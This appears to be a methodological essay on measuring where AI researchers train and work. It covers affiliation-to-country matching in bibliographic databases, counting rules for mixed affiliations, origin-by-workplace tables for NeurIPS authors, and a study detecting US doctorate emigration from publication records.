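Tables like these depend on software that turns address lines into countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for Georgetown's Merged Academic Corpus describes the steps. The corpus uses the raw text of each affiliation, not the cleaned versions from its data suppliers. A matching program groups the different spellings of an organisation under one name and looks for that organisation in ROR, the register that OpenAlex also uses. If ROR lists the organisation, the corpus uses the country given there. If not, it uses the country the program inferred, or leaves the field blank if there is no usable information.

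In the corpus, 28% of distinct organisations have no country. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts a firm with one paper the same as Tsinghua, and small organisations are presumably the most likely to lack a country. An analyst needs the share of *authors* without a country, which can be far lower. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) used a language model to read the headers of about 74,000 computational linguistics papers. Only 38.5% of the affiliations came with a printed country, but after the study filled the gaps from ROR, 99.5% of the academic affiliations had one.

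The study assigned most countries from the institution's name, which works only if the name is unique. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang. The study uses the country printed in the affiliation to tell such institutions apart, but most affiliations don't include one.

OpenAlex has matched over 150 million address strings to some 130,000 institutions. The University of British Columbia alone appears in almost 200,000 versions. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98% and recall above 90% for most academic institutions. It reports more errors for companies and small institutes, which often have short names made of common words and may not be listed in the Research Organization Registry (ROR). When the right organisation is missing from the registry, the program can choose the most similar name, even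 if it belongs to an organisation in another country. It linked the "System Equipments Div." of a Japanese engineering firm to a Chinese organisation with almost the same name. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) found that Microsoft Academic, an older database, had listed papers from the University of Babylon's College of Information Technology, in Iraq, under an institution of that name in Pakistan.

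Companies matter more in AI than in most sciences, so errors in labelling them deserve a separate check. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared OpenAlex's company labels with the raw addresses and found no matching keyword in the address for 9% of a company's papers on average, and for 22% of Uber's. These figures are upper limits on the error because some of the unmatched labels were correct. For example, OpenAlex correctly labelled an address that mentioned only the Watson Research Center as "IBM (United States)".

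Even a low error rate can bias a comparison if it differs between countries, and OpenAlex's institution labels favour Western institutions. The clearest evidence is the gap described earlier, in which many Chinese journal articles had affiliation text but no linked institution. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) also found fluctuations in the database's figures for China, which readers could mistake for changes in Chinese science. Suppose the software recognises 95% of American addresses and 85% of Chinese ones. If each country published 1,000 papers, the database would show 950 American and 850 Chinese papers, a 12% American lead created entirely by the software. To measure the bias, an analyst can draw several hundred raw address lines at random, including those the software left blank, assign them to countries by hand, and calculate precision and recall for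 each country.

Missing affiliations need a separate check for each conference because coverage varies widely. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the share of papers with a known institution in its database: almost 100% for AAAI, 74% for NeurIPS, 35% for ACL, a language-processing conference, and 17% for ICRA, a robotics conference. If China led the US by six points among papers with known institutions, then at NeurIPS's coverage the US would need a lead of about 17 points among the missing papers to draw level. That is unlikely unless American affiliations are systematically more likely to be missing. At ACL's coverage, the US would need a lead of only about three points, so the result would be very weak evidence that China leads overall.

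Changes to the databases can also distort trends. When the Emerging Technology Observatory introduced its present matching program, it gained more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but some countries' publication counts went down, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes user reports that fewer records had affiliations after OpenAlex released a rebuilt version in November 2025. The difference between a 2024 figure from an old download and a 2026 figure from a new one may therefore come from the rebuild, so the whole series should come from one copy of the database.

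Comparing two databases shows where they disagree, but finding out which is right requires checking the published paper. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined disagreements between OpenAlex and Scopus, a commercial competitor, and found errors in both, as well as differences in what each counts as part of an institution.

### Authors with more than one possible country

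Even a perfect matching program would leave some authors with two plausible countries. These cases need a rule set before counting starts, and a second count under a different rule to check whether the ranking changes.

An author who lists a university and a company in the same country can be assigned to that country. If the two are in different countries, the sensible default is to split the author equally between the countries in both headcounts and paper counts, because full counting would put the same person in two national totals.

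Some studies allow only one affiliation per author, so the choice of affiliation matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed list of companies and universities. It assigns each author to an institution on the list if they have one, and otherwise to the first affiliation on the record. This is reasonable for comparing the listed institutions, but a similar rule would give misleading results in a national count. A British ministry that gave priority to British institutions would credit the UK with 0.25 of the four-author paper instead of 0.125, and a Chinese ministry that gave priority to Chinese institutions would credit the same author entirely to China.

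Assigning all the authors who list both countries to one country, and then all of them to the other, shows whether the ranking depends on how they are counted. If 1,000 researchers list only China, 920 list only the UK and 60 list both, China leads by 1,000 to 980 even when the UK gets all 60. If 100 list both, the UK leads by 1,020 to 1,000 when it gets all of them. The ranking doesn't depend on the assignment when the gap between the two countries' single-country authors is larger than the number of authors they share.

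**Foreign branches.** Google DeepMind's researchers in London work in Britain for an American company. A count of people by work country should use the office's location by default, which places them in Britain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead assigns each company's papers to the parent's home country. That suits its subject, which is the models that American and Chinese companies use, but it would leave people who live in Britain out of the British count.

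A dataset can mislead if it assigns some papers to the country printed on them and others to the country listed for the institution, without saying so. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* merges DeepMind into Google. It takes the country from the paper's header if there is one, and otherwise from the institution's register entry. A paper from DeepMind's London office therefore counts as British if it prints "UK", but presumably as American if it prints only the laboratory's name, so two colleagues in the same office could be assigned to different countries.

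An analyst can see how much this choice matters by counting authors once by the location of their office and once by the country of its parent company. Britain has 230 first authors in The Economist's count, only 20 more than Germany. If 21 of Britain's worked at foreign-owned laboratories and none of Germany's did, counting by parent company would put Germany ahead. Counting American-owned laboratories in China this way would similarly shift the comparison between the top two countries in America's favour.

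**Visiting posts.** Doctoral students in AI move around a lot. One Oxford student whose career history appears in *Authors on topic* spent parts of 2023 as an intern at an institute in Germany and at a university in Hong Kong, while still enrolled at Oxford. A paper from either internship might carry the host's address. The default should be the main post, which here is Oxford. Publication data doesn't label addresses as temporary, but an analyst can approximate this default by ignoring any country that appears on an author's papers in a single year when another country appears both before and after it. The analyst then restores the ignored addresses and counts again. The default is most likely to shrink the totals of countries whose companies take many foreign interns.

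A paper can take a year to appear, so the affiliation it lists may be where an author used to work. That affiliation is still the correct one for crediting the paper, because the work happened there. The Merged Academic Corpus follows the same principle, so a professor who moves from Georgetown to Oxford keeps the Georgetown affiliation on the papers published there. Old affiliations do cause errors when counting people at a given date. The default is to use each person's most recent paper and to set the date of the count at least a year in the past, so that the next papers have had time to appear. Moving that date by a year and repeating the count shows how many people have an out-of-date address.

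Databases also make the reverse mistake and attach a later employer to older work. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, was developed at the University of Toronto in 2012. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, and OpenAlex credited the reprint to OpenAI because one author, Ilya Sutskever, worked there by then. In a national count, this error assigns a Canadian paper to the United States. Using the earliest version of each paper prevents most of these errors.

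Author profiles can supply missing countries if their dates match the paper's. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) accepted a country from an author's profile only if the profile listed that affiliation for the year of publication. This filled in the country for 34,982 first- and last-author positions. The study kept every country it found for an author, which amounts to full counting, so a headcount based on its method would need to divide authors with more than one country between those countries.

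**Hong Kong and Taiwan.** ISO 3166-1, the international list of country codes, gives Hong Kong and Taiwan their own codes. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls anything on that list a "country" but notes that the term is only shorthand. Sallan also keeps Hong Kong separate. The Economist's list has no row for Hong Kong or Taiwan and presumably includes both in China's total.

The best default is to code mainland China and Hong Kong separately, since readers cannot split a combined figure, and to publish a combined figure as well. If the study uses full counting, the combined figure has to be recounted from the papers, because many papers have authors in both places and adding the two shares would count them twice. Some readers of the ICLR 2026 chart made this mistake when they added Hong Kong's 7.7% to the mainland's 44% and concluded that China had more than half of all the papers.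 Both percentages were also shares of the credits earned by 50 institutions, not shares of all papers. Fractional credits can be added without double counting. In the fractional version of that count, the mainland trailed the US by 0.2 points, so including Hong Kong would put China ahead if Hong Kong's share were above 0.2 points.

The NeurIPS totals are almost as sensitive. Hong Kong had about 15% of the combined Chinese credits in the ICLR chart. If the same proportion held among NeurIPS first authors, about 320 of China's 2,152 papers would come from Hong Kong, leaving the mainland with roughly 1,830 to America's 1,810. If the Chinese total also included two dozen papers from Taiwan, the US would be ahead of the mainland. The 15% is probably too high, because the ICLR chart credits countries for taking part in a paper, not for leading it, so the mainland may well be ahead. But the published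 table doesn't show whether mainland China or the United States led more papers at NeurIPS 2025.

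## Separating where researchers trained from where they work

A table of origin country (the country of the first degree) against work country shows whether a country's AI researchers took their first degree there or came from abroad, and where the people it educated went on to work. A count by work country alone can't show either. Each row is an origin country, each column is a work country, and each cell gives the share of all authors with that combination.

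### Production, retention and dependence

Write $N_{ij}$ for the share of all authors who took a first degree in country $i$ and now work in country $j$. Then

$$\text{production}_i=\sum_j N_{ij}\qquad \text{retention}_i=\frac{N_{ii}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}\qquad \text{dependence of } j \text{ on } i=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

In a table with a row for each country where authors started and a column for each country where they work, production is a row total, the share of all authors who started in a country. Retention is the share of those authors who stayed there. Dependence is the share of a country's workforce that came from one particular origin, so its denominator is the column total.

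A group's share of authors depends heavily on the denominator. At NeurIPS 2019, researchers who earned their first degrees in China and worked at US institutions made up 56% of authors with Chinese first degrees, 27% of authors at US institutions and about 16% of all authors.

Tracker studies rarely publish the cells, but they usually publish enough to calculate them. A cell equals the origin's share of all authors times the fraction of people from that origin who work in the country. It also equals the country's share of all authors times the fraction of its workforce who came from that origin. Sheehan and Zhuang give both sets of figures for 2019, so one calculation can be checked against the other. The first gives 16.2% (29% × 56%) and the second gives 15.9% (59% × 27%). The other cells can be calculated by multiplication or subtraction.

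| Origin, NeurIPS 2019 | Works in US | Works in China | Works elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16 | 11 | 2 | 29 |
| US | 18 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Other countries | 25 | 0 | 26 | 51 |
| All | 59 | 11 | 30 | 100 |

These are percentages of all authors. Europe accounts for 17 of the 51 points in the third row and 10 of the 30 points for authors who work elsewhere.

The US educated 20% of the authors and employed 59%. It retained about nine in ten of those it educated, and 69% of the authors working there were educated in other countries. China educated 29% and employed 11%. It retained 37% of those it educated, or 10.7% of all the authors, so nearly all the authors working in China were also educated there.

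### The 2022 and 2025 tables

MacroPolo found that 47% of the researchers in its 2022 sample took their first degrees in China, and The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* gives about 18% for the US from the same study. In the same year, 42% worked in the US and 28% in China. According to The Economist, China retained 58% of its researchers that year, or about 27% of all authors in the sample. KrASIA reports that 38% of the researchers at US organisations had Chinese first degrees. MacroPolo found that people with Chinese or American first degrees made up 75% of that group, so about 37% had American first degrees.

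In The Economist's 2025 data on NeurIPS authors, China accounts for 37% by workplace and 51% by origin, and the US for 32% and 12%. Of the authors from China, 68% had stayed there. They make up 34.7% of all authors (68% of 51%), which is nearly all of the 37% working in China. The remainder, whom China drew from elsewhere, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.4% of all authors because of rounding alone. Roughly 35% of US-based authors had a Chinese first degree, so about 11% of all authors (35% of 32%) were educated in China and working in the US. About as many US-based authors had American first degrees, so that group is also about 11% of the total.

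| Year and origin | Works in US | Works in China | Works elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: China | 16 | 27 | 4 | 47 |
| 2022: US | 16 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2022: other countries | 10 | 1 | 24 | 35 |
| 2022: all | 42 | 28 | 30 | 100 |
| 2025: China | 11 | 35 | 5 | 51 |
| 2025: US | 11 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2025: other countries | 10 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| 2025: all | 32 | 37 | 31 | 100 |

The US share of authors fell by 27 percentage points between 2019 and 2025. Researchers from China account for only 5 of those points, although most commentary on these studies is about them. Americans account for 7, and researchers from the rest of the world account for the other 15. This last group's members at US institutions fell from 25% of all authors to 10%. About half of the group worked in the US in 2019, and about a quarter did by 2025. These figures come from subtraction and may include some people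 whose degrees nobody could find, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. MacroPolo's data show the same pattern without subtraction, at least up to 2022, with Americans and Chinese combined rising from 58% to 75% of researchers at US institutions.

### A second count for 2025

In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived MacroPolo's tracker in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. The team used researchers' self-reported career histories on OpenReview to trace more than 10,000 people from first degree to current employer (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). ifeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article by Ma, gives the exact number as 10,280.

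| 2025 | The Economist | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Origin China | 51% | 57% |
| Origin US | 12% | 13% |
| Works in China | 37% | 41% |
| Works in US | 32% | 34% |
| China's retention | 68% | 69% |

All four shares are higher in the Carnegie count. This may be because The Economist kept people with unknown degrees or employers in its total while Carnegie counted only people with complete histories, but that is a guess. Retention hardly differs, because people with no usable record are left out of both its numerator and its denominator. It is therefore better for comparing studies than any share of all authors.

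The two counts disagree about how US dependence on Chinese-trained researchers has changed. Carnegie reports that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but going from KrASIA's 38% to The Economist's 35% would be a fall of 3 points. The 2022 sample was small, so the direction of the change is too uncertain to base policy on.

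Carnegie also revised the 2022 baseline. MacroPolo originally put the share of top AI researchers working in the US at 42% and in China at 28%. In Carnegie's series, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the US share fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. That is a US decline of 12 points, but comparing MacroPolo's 2022 figure with Carnegie's 2025 figure would give a decline of 8.

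Carnegie's retention rates for 2025 were 89% for the US, 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe. If Europe's rate treats the continent as one place, a researcher who moves from Germany to Switzerland counts as retained, and the average European country's own rate is below 60%.

### Net gains are not annual flows

Carnegie reports that the US had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where people work now with where they took their first degree, so they are not counts of people who moved that year. The US gain is 20.9% of 10,280, and that percentage is the US share of workplaces minus its share of first degrees. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and left for Pittsburgh in 2004 still counts toward the US gain for 2025.

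The study's best-known number has also been misread. Carnegie found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the US for every one of American origin in China. A summary line in The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described this as movement, with one person going from the US to China for every 30 going the other way. The number is a ratio of two stocks, so it doesn't show how many people moved in any year.

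The 30 to 1 ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the US to American-origin researchers in China depends on the sizes of the two pools as well as how readily people move. Carnegie's sample has about 4.4 researchers of Chinese origin for every American one, so the ratio means that a researcher from China is about seven times as likely to be in the US as an American is to be in China. About 1,800 of the Chinese-origin researchers, or 31%, worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the US, the ratio would imply only about 60 people with American first degrees working in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1. If that sample was about as large as the 675 authors of 2019, the American side of the ratio was only two or three people, and the fall from 46 to 30 could easily be due to chance.

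### What the first degree gets wrong

Lin has a Malaysian passport and a first degree from China. A dataset would probably count Lin as American by country of first publication and most likely as Chinese by surname. Each of these four proxies assigns a different kind of person to the wrong country.

Classifying researchers by the country of their first degree means that a student from Shanghai who goes to college in Michigan and stays in America counts as American in every cell. MacroPolo's study of NeurIPS 2018 used the country of the high school when it could find one, and acknowledged the error in the remaining cases. This error has little effect on the large cells. If one in ten of the US-based "American" authors in 2025 was really from China, China's retention would fall from 68% to 67%. It can greatly distort small cells, because a Chinese student who returns home after an American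 first degree is counted among the 60 or fewer "Americans" in China, and could well be typical of that group.

The same MacroPolo study left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find their first degrees. It suggested that this partly offsets the error from degrees taken abroad. The two errors do partly offset each other in the split between US and Chinese workplaces, since one misses people in the US and the other misses people in China. But they do not offset each other in the total, because both make China's share of origins too low.

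The effect of missing degree records on measured retention depends on which researchers are hard to trace. If 68 of 100 researchers from China stayed, and an analyst couldn't find degrees for 15% of those at home and 5% of those abroad, measured retention would be 65.5% rather than 68%.

Carnegie's count is missing more data, because it traced only 40% of the authors. China led the US by 6.4 points in that group, so an American lead of 4.3 points among the other 60% would make the two countries equal. Such a lead is unlikely, because The Economist's separate sample also put China ahead, by 5 points.

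The **country of first publication** is the easiest proxy to collect for where a researcher trained, because a program can read it from a database without CVs. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAlex to study 8,179 scientists in all fields who moved between countries once and had careers of at least five years both before and after the move. The most common origins were the US, the UK, Germany, Canada and Italy. China was the second most common destination but not among the top five origins.

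Using the country of first publication as a researcher's origin suits a study of how moving changes collaboration, but it would badly distort a study of where talent comes from, because most scientists first publish in graduate school. A student who leaves Beijing after a first degree and first publishes from Pittsburgh would be counted as American, and as an American emigrant if she later went home.

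MacroPolo found that nearly 60% of the Chinese-born authors at NeurIPS 2018 had gone to graduate school in the US and 35% in China. If the split was about the same in 2019, and everyone first published as a graduate student, China's share of origins that year would drop from 29% to about 10%, and the American share would rise from 20% to at least 37%. Some undergraduates do publish, so the shifts would be a little smaller.

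In MacroPolo's study of NeurIPS 2018, about 88% of the authors with Chinese surnames were born in China, so using surnames to identify Chinese-born researchers had a precision of about 88%. The recall is unknown because the study did not look for Chinese-born authors with other surnames. The precision won't carry over to other places. Most Singaporeans have Chinese surnames, as do many Americans whose grandparents were born in the US, so counting surnames overstates how much either country depends on China.

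Citizenship is the right measure for some purposes because visa rules depend on it, but CVs seldom list it and it can change. Researchers from China who have spent decades in America are the most likely to have become US citizens. Counting by citizenship would remove them from China's total and make its retention rate look higher than it is.

The country of a researcher's first degree is the best of these measures for a table of production and retention, because it shows which country's universities taught them and never changes.

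### Why the cohort has exactly 100 people

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the authors from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked or studied at US institutions. There were exactly 100 of them, but the published percentages imply more. Of the 675 authors in the sample, 56% of 29% is 110 people, and 27% of 59% is 108.

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the two calculations still give 107 and 105 when every percentage is at the bottom of its rounding range. The headquarters rule doesn't explain it either. The study defined the 100 by where the institution is headquartered, but MacroPolo used the same rule for its chart of origins at US institutions, evidently the source of the 27%.

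Missing records would explain the gap. If MacroPolo calculated its percentages only for authors whose histories it could find, it would need to have found about 615 to 630 of the 675, or a little over 90%, for both calculations to give 100. That is plausible for a search of LinkedIn pages and personal websites, but the methodology note doesn't mention excluding anyone. Sheehan and Zhuang may also have removed a few misidentified people when they returned to the data. The gap remains unexplained, and anyone who reuses the 2019 table should treat its cells as accurate only to within about 10%.

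### Why more of China's researchers are at home

China's retention rose from 37% to 68% in six years. The obvious reading is that people who would once have left are now staying, but other changes can produce the same percentage. Start with 100 researchers from China, 37 at home and 63 abroad:

| What changes | At home | Abroad | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 people who would have left now stay | 68 | 32 | 68% |
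| 97 more people enter the field at home | 134 | 63 | 68% |
| 46 places abroad disappear and those people leave the field | 37 | 17 | 69% |

Headcounts help to tell these apart. Infoproc's *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) puts the number of NeurIPS 2019 authors at about 5,000. Multiplying the shares by 5,000 authors for 2019 and 25,677 for 2025 gives rough headcounts.

| Authors from China | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
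|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 540 | 8,900 | 17 times |
| In the US | 810 | 2,900 | 3.5 times |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 1,300 | 13 times |
| All | 1,450 | 13,100 | 9 times |

The number of researchers from China working abroad more than quadrupled in this period, but the total number of researchers from China grew much faster. Retention could have risen this far without anyone going home. If everyone in the 2019 group had stayed where they were and 72% of the newcomers had worked in China, retention would have reached 68%. Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort fits this, since 87 of its 100 researchers were still at US institutions in 2025.

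Several other sources also provide evidence of entry. MacroPolo (2019) counted about 100 China-educated authors at NeurIPS in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later. ifeng reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 0.5 million in the United States, and many of the Chinese graduates would have been finishing doctorates in 2025. The anonymous *China AI Atlas*, which should be treated with some caution, infers doctoral cohorts from OpenReview profiles and finds 164 graduates in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. It notes that snapshot ratios can mislead when the newest cohorts are this large, because many of their members haven't yet had to decide where to settle. For example, a doctoral student in Beijing counts as retained today but may be in Toronto in two years.

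But entry can't explain the whole change, because retention would still be 37% if the newcomers had gone abroad at the 2019 rate. Much of the change seems to happen at graduate school. Among Chinese-born authors at NeurIPS, 35% had attended graduate school in China in 2018, compared with about three fifths in 2025, according to The Economist. The 2018 figure is based on about 60 people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

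It is harder to establish why they stay. Carnegie points to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules, including a 2020 presidential proclamation that suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. The proclamation came early enough that it could have affected people who published in 2025.

Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026) reports that international applications to American doctoral programmes for 2026–27 fell by 21% and student visas by 23%. These declines will not show up in author lists until around 2030. It is also unclear how much of the fall in applications is due to recent restrictions, since students may be applying less because they expect a refusal or because they would rather stay at home.

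An analyst with the individual records could tell whether more graduates are staying or more people are entering the field by comparing graduates of the same university over time. Tsinghua graduates, for example, were 4% of authors in 2025, or about 1,000 people. If retention rose among Tsinghua graduates of the same age, people who would once have left are staying. If their retention was flat and the increase came from universities that had hardly any NeurIPS authors in 2019, the field has grown in places that never sent many people abroad.

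India shows that higher retention isn't always good news. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian researchers in its 2019 sample worked abroad, while one fifth of those in its 2022 sample had stayed in India. India's share of researchers by country of origin also fell between the two samples, and Carnegie reports that by 2025 it had fallen another 2 points and a smaller share of Indian researchers worked in the US. Retention can rise because fewer of a country's graduates succeed abroad.

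The Indian figures also rest on very few people. China Banking News puts India's share of the 2019 authors at 8%, which is 54 people. An estimate of one fifth from a group that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even taken at face value, the figures show that four in five were still leaving, which supports the description of India in Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग*, a Hindi newspaper article from November 2026, as failing to keep its scientists.

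### Which view suits which decision

A ministry deciding how many university places to fund should look at production. In the NeurIPS data, 4.3 times as many authors took their first degree in China as in the US. China also awarded 3.4 times as many science and engineering degrees in 2020, so the number of graduates would predict most of the gap. The remaining factor of about 1.25 might reflect teaching, the choice of field or the incentive to publish at NeurIPS. Authors in 2025 mostly finished their first degrees at least five years earlier, so a reform made today won't affect the measure until the 2030s.

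Data on where researchers work is enough to measure a country's current strength. A researcher from Chennai at Stanford adds as much to American research as one from Ohio. Data on where researchers trained is misleading for this purpose. In 2019, China was already the largest source of NeurIPS authors but employed only 11% of them.

Judging immigration policy requires the off-diagonal cells, which count researchers who work outside the country where they trained. In 2020 MacroPolo asked what would happen if every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave the US and went home. It estimated that the American lead would shrink by two thirds, which matches the fall from 48 points to 16 in the 2019 table. In the 2025 table the US would go from 32% to 21% and China from 37% to 48%, so China's lead would grow from 5 points to 27. This is an upper limit, because many of these researchers are now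 American citizens or permanent residents and others would go to Canada or Britain. A milder rule that only stopped new arrivals would leave the present figures unchanged but reduce the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the US over a decade or more. In The Washington Post, Ma instead recommends repealing the 2020 proclamation, arguing that American progress in AI relies heavily on researchers from China.

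## Detecting moves between countries in publication records

A table of where researchers earned their first degrees and where they work shows that people moved but not when, so it can't be used to test whether a policy change made a difference. Publication records can supply the dates, because researchers who change country start listing a new address on their papers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, by Dror Shvadron, Hansen Zhang, Lee Fleming and Daniel Gross, is a good guide to the method because it reports error rates for most of the steps.

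The team began with about 800,000 people who earned science or engineering doctorates at US universities between 1980 and 2019 and whose dissertations are in ProQuest, a commercial archive. In every year, the archive covers at least 90% as many doctorates as the official US census of new graduates. The gap has grown because some universities now put dissertations in their own open repositories, which is probably unrelated to whether their graduates emigrate.

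### Linking a name to a person

A dissertation doesn't show what its author published later, so the team searched OpenAlex for papers that anyone with a matching name published in the 15 years after each doctorate. The search allowed for nicknames (Bob for Robert) and for some authors who give only a first initial. It covered doctorates back to 1950 and produced 272 million candidate links for 1.1 million graduates, an average of about 246 papers each. Most of these papers were by other people with the same name.

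To check which links were correct, the team used 71,563 graduates who also had ORCID records, where researchers list their own degrees and papers. It found many errors in the ORCID identifiers OpenAlex attaches to papers, so it kept only those that authors had confirmed themselves. This gave about 379,000 candidate links that could be checked, of which only 51,132 (13%) were correct. For names that software classed as East Asian, about 6% of links were correct.

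A neural network, the matching model, then scored each candidate. It compared the subjects of the dissertation and the paper using their titles and abstracts. It also checked whether the paper cited the graduate's earlier work and whether the dissertation's supervisor was a co-author, and factored in how common the name was and how many years separated the two documents. A paper on protein folding by a Wei Zhang is a poor match for a dissertation on speech recognition, but a good match for one on protein structure if the supervisor is also a co-author.

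### Why precision depends on the mix

The team trained the matching model on 25,000 correct and 25,000 incorrect links. On this balanced set, its precision was 96.6% and its recall was 97.1%. On all 379,000 candidates, recall was 97.7%, but precision fell to 83.2% because correct links were much rarer than in the balanced set.

| Links | Right | Wrong | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Precision |
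|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model, balanced set | 25,000 | 25,000 | about 24,300 | about 850 | 96.6% |
| Matching model, real proportions | 51,132 | 328,024 | 49,968 | 10,086 | 83.2% |
| Second model, links already accepted | 49,968 | 10,086 | 44,046 | 1,400 | 96.9% |

The matching model accepts about 3% of the wrong links in both of the first two rows, but the ratio of wrong links to right ones is more than six to one in the real data, instead of one to one.

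East Asian names have about 16 wrong candidates for every right one. If the model also accepted 3% of those wrong candidates, about a third of the papers credited to these graduates would belong to someone else (67% precision). That would be a serious problem for a study of migration, because many of the graduates most likely to leave the US have East Asian names.

To address this, the team trained a second model only on links that the matching model had accepted, so that it learned to tell right links from wrong ones in the hard cases. Its precision was just 89.0% on a balanced test, but five out of six of the links it received in practice were already right, so this time the mix of links raised its precision. It removed 86% of the wrong links and 12% of the right ones. Overall precision was then 96.9% and stayed high across ethnic groups, while overall recall was 86.1%.

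The 96.9% figure comes from graduates with ORCID records, and matching was probably harder in the full run. The matching model accepted 15.8% of candidates in the ORCID group but only 8.5% in the full run, which implies that about 6% of the candidates there were correct matches. If both models made errors at the same rates as in the ORCID group, the full run's final precision was about 93%.

At that precision, a graduate with the average 15 linked papers would have one that belongs to someone else if the errors were spread evenly. In the tests, though, most graduates had almost no wrong links, and the errors were concentrated in a few whose links were almost all wrong. These few were matched to a namesake's papers, and if the namesake works in Seoul, the graduate will seem to have emigrated there.

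### From an address to a move

Detecting moves requires assigning a country to each of a graduate's papers. OpenAlex's own labels favour Western institutions, so the team instead used the 5.8 million distinct affiliation lines that authors had typed. A program that searched for the names of countries, US states and universities assigned a country to 67.8% of these lines, and the language model GPT-4o did so for another 15.6%. The remaining 16.6% have no assigned country. Most of these are plausibly foreign, because American addresses often include a state. If so, the method will miss some moves.

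The team then counted each graduate's papers by country and year, and marked a year as foreign if papers with foreign affiliations outnumbered those with American ones. They treated a long enough run of foreign years as a move, dated it to the start of the longest run, and took the most common foreign country in that year as the destination. Requiring a run screens out most visiting posts and one-off collaborations.

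Suppose Lin, the hypothetical researcher who left Pittsburgh for London in 2022, published two papers with a Pittsburgh address that year, one from each city in 2023, two from London in 2024 and three from London in 2025. The tie in 2023 doesn't count as a foreign year, so her run of foreign years starts in 2024, two years after she moved. A rule that requires two foreign years can't confirm the move until the end of 2025.

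To choose the length of the run, the team compared its inferred moves with job histories in ORCID. It also varied how confident the models had to be about a link. A two-year run and a link probability of at least 70% gave the best combination of precision and recall. The team used a lenient rule and a strict one to show the range of uncertainty. The table applies all three rules to an invented group in which 25% of graduates actually left.

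| Foreign years in a row | Minimum link probability | Precision | Recall | Rate it would measure | Correction factor | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0.752 | 0.868 | 28.9% | 0.87 | 25% |
| Two | 70% | 0.854 | 0.805 | 23.6% | 1.06 | 25% |
| Four | 80% | 0.926 | 0.669 | 18.1% | 1.38 | 25% |

The correction factor is precision divided by recall, as for the paper counts in the opening section. Of the moves the four-year rule detects, 93% are real, but it misses a third of the people who left, so its rate is far too low. The one-year rule catches more of them but also flags many who stayed. The four-year rule is best for making a list of emigrants to interview. The two-year rule is best for estimating a national rate because the number of people it wrongly flags nearly equals the number it misses.

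Each factor applies only to figures produced by its own rule. The team's headline figure of 25% comes from the two-year rule, so the factor to use is 1.06, which gives 26.5%. Multiplying the 25% by 1.38, the factor for a different rule, would be meaningless.

The factors also work only if people leave about as often in the group under study as in the ORCID group. Suppose the two-year rule wrongly flags 4.6% of the people who stayed, as it would in the table. In a group where only 5% left, it would flag 8.4% as having left, and the correction would raise this to 8.9%, nearly double the true rate. In the team's tests, the rule likewise did best for East Asian, Indian and Muslim names, whose holders often move, and worse for British and European Jewish surnames, whose holders seldom do. Comparing emigration among Chinese and British graduates of American universities would therefore require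 separate factors for each group.

### How many leave

About 10% of the graduates left the US within five years of the doctorate (12% according to the caption of the study's main chart), 20% within ten and 25% within 15. The 15-year rate is about half the share of graduates who were foreign nationals. If hardly any Americans left, about half of the foreign graduates were still in the US after 15 years. The team couldn't test this directly because its nationality data, from a government survey, have no names to match.

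Subtracting these rates from 100% does not quite give a stay rate, because the method records one move per person and no returns. A graduate who spent three years in Zurich and came back may still count as having left, so the 15-year stay rate could be somewhat higher than 75%.

For graduates whose dissertations relate to AI, the 15-year rate is between 20% and 30%, and the corrected range would be 21% to 32%. The rate covers only people who graduated by 2009, well before the current AI boom and recent changes in visa policy. A language model classified the dissertations, and the team checked its labels systematically only for quantum science, where the number of dissertations it found at each university closely followed the number of quantum papers published there. The labels also divide AI dissertations into subfields, including one for safety, trust and security, so an analyst could in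 principle measure how many graduates trained in that area leave.

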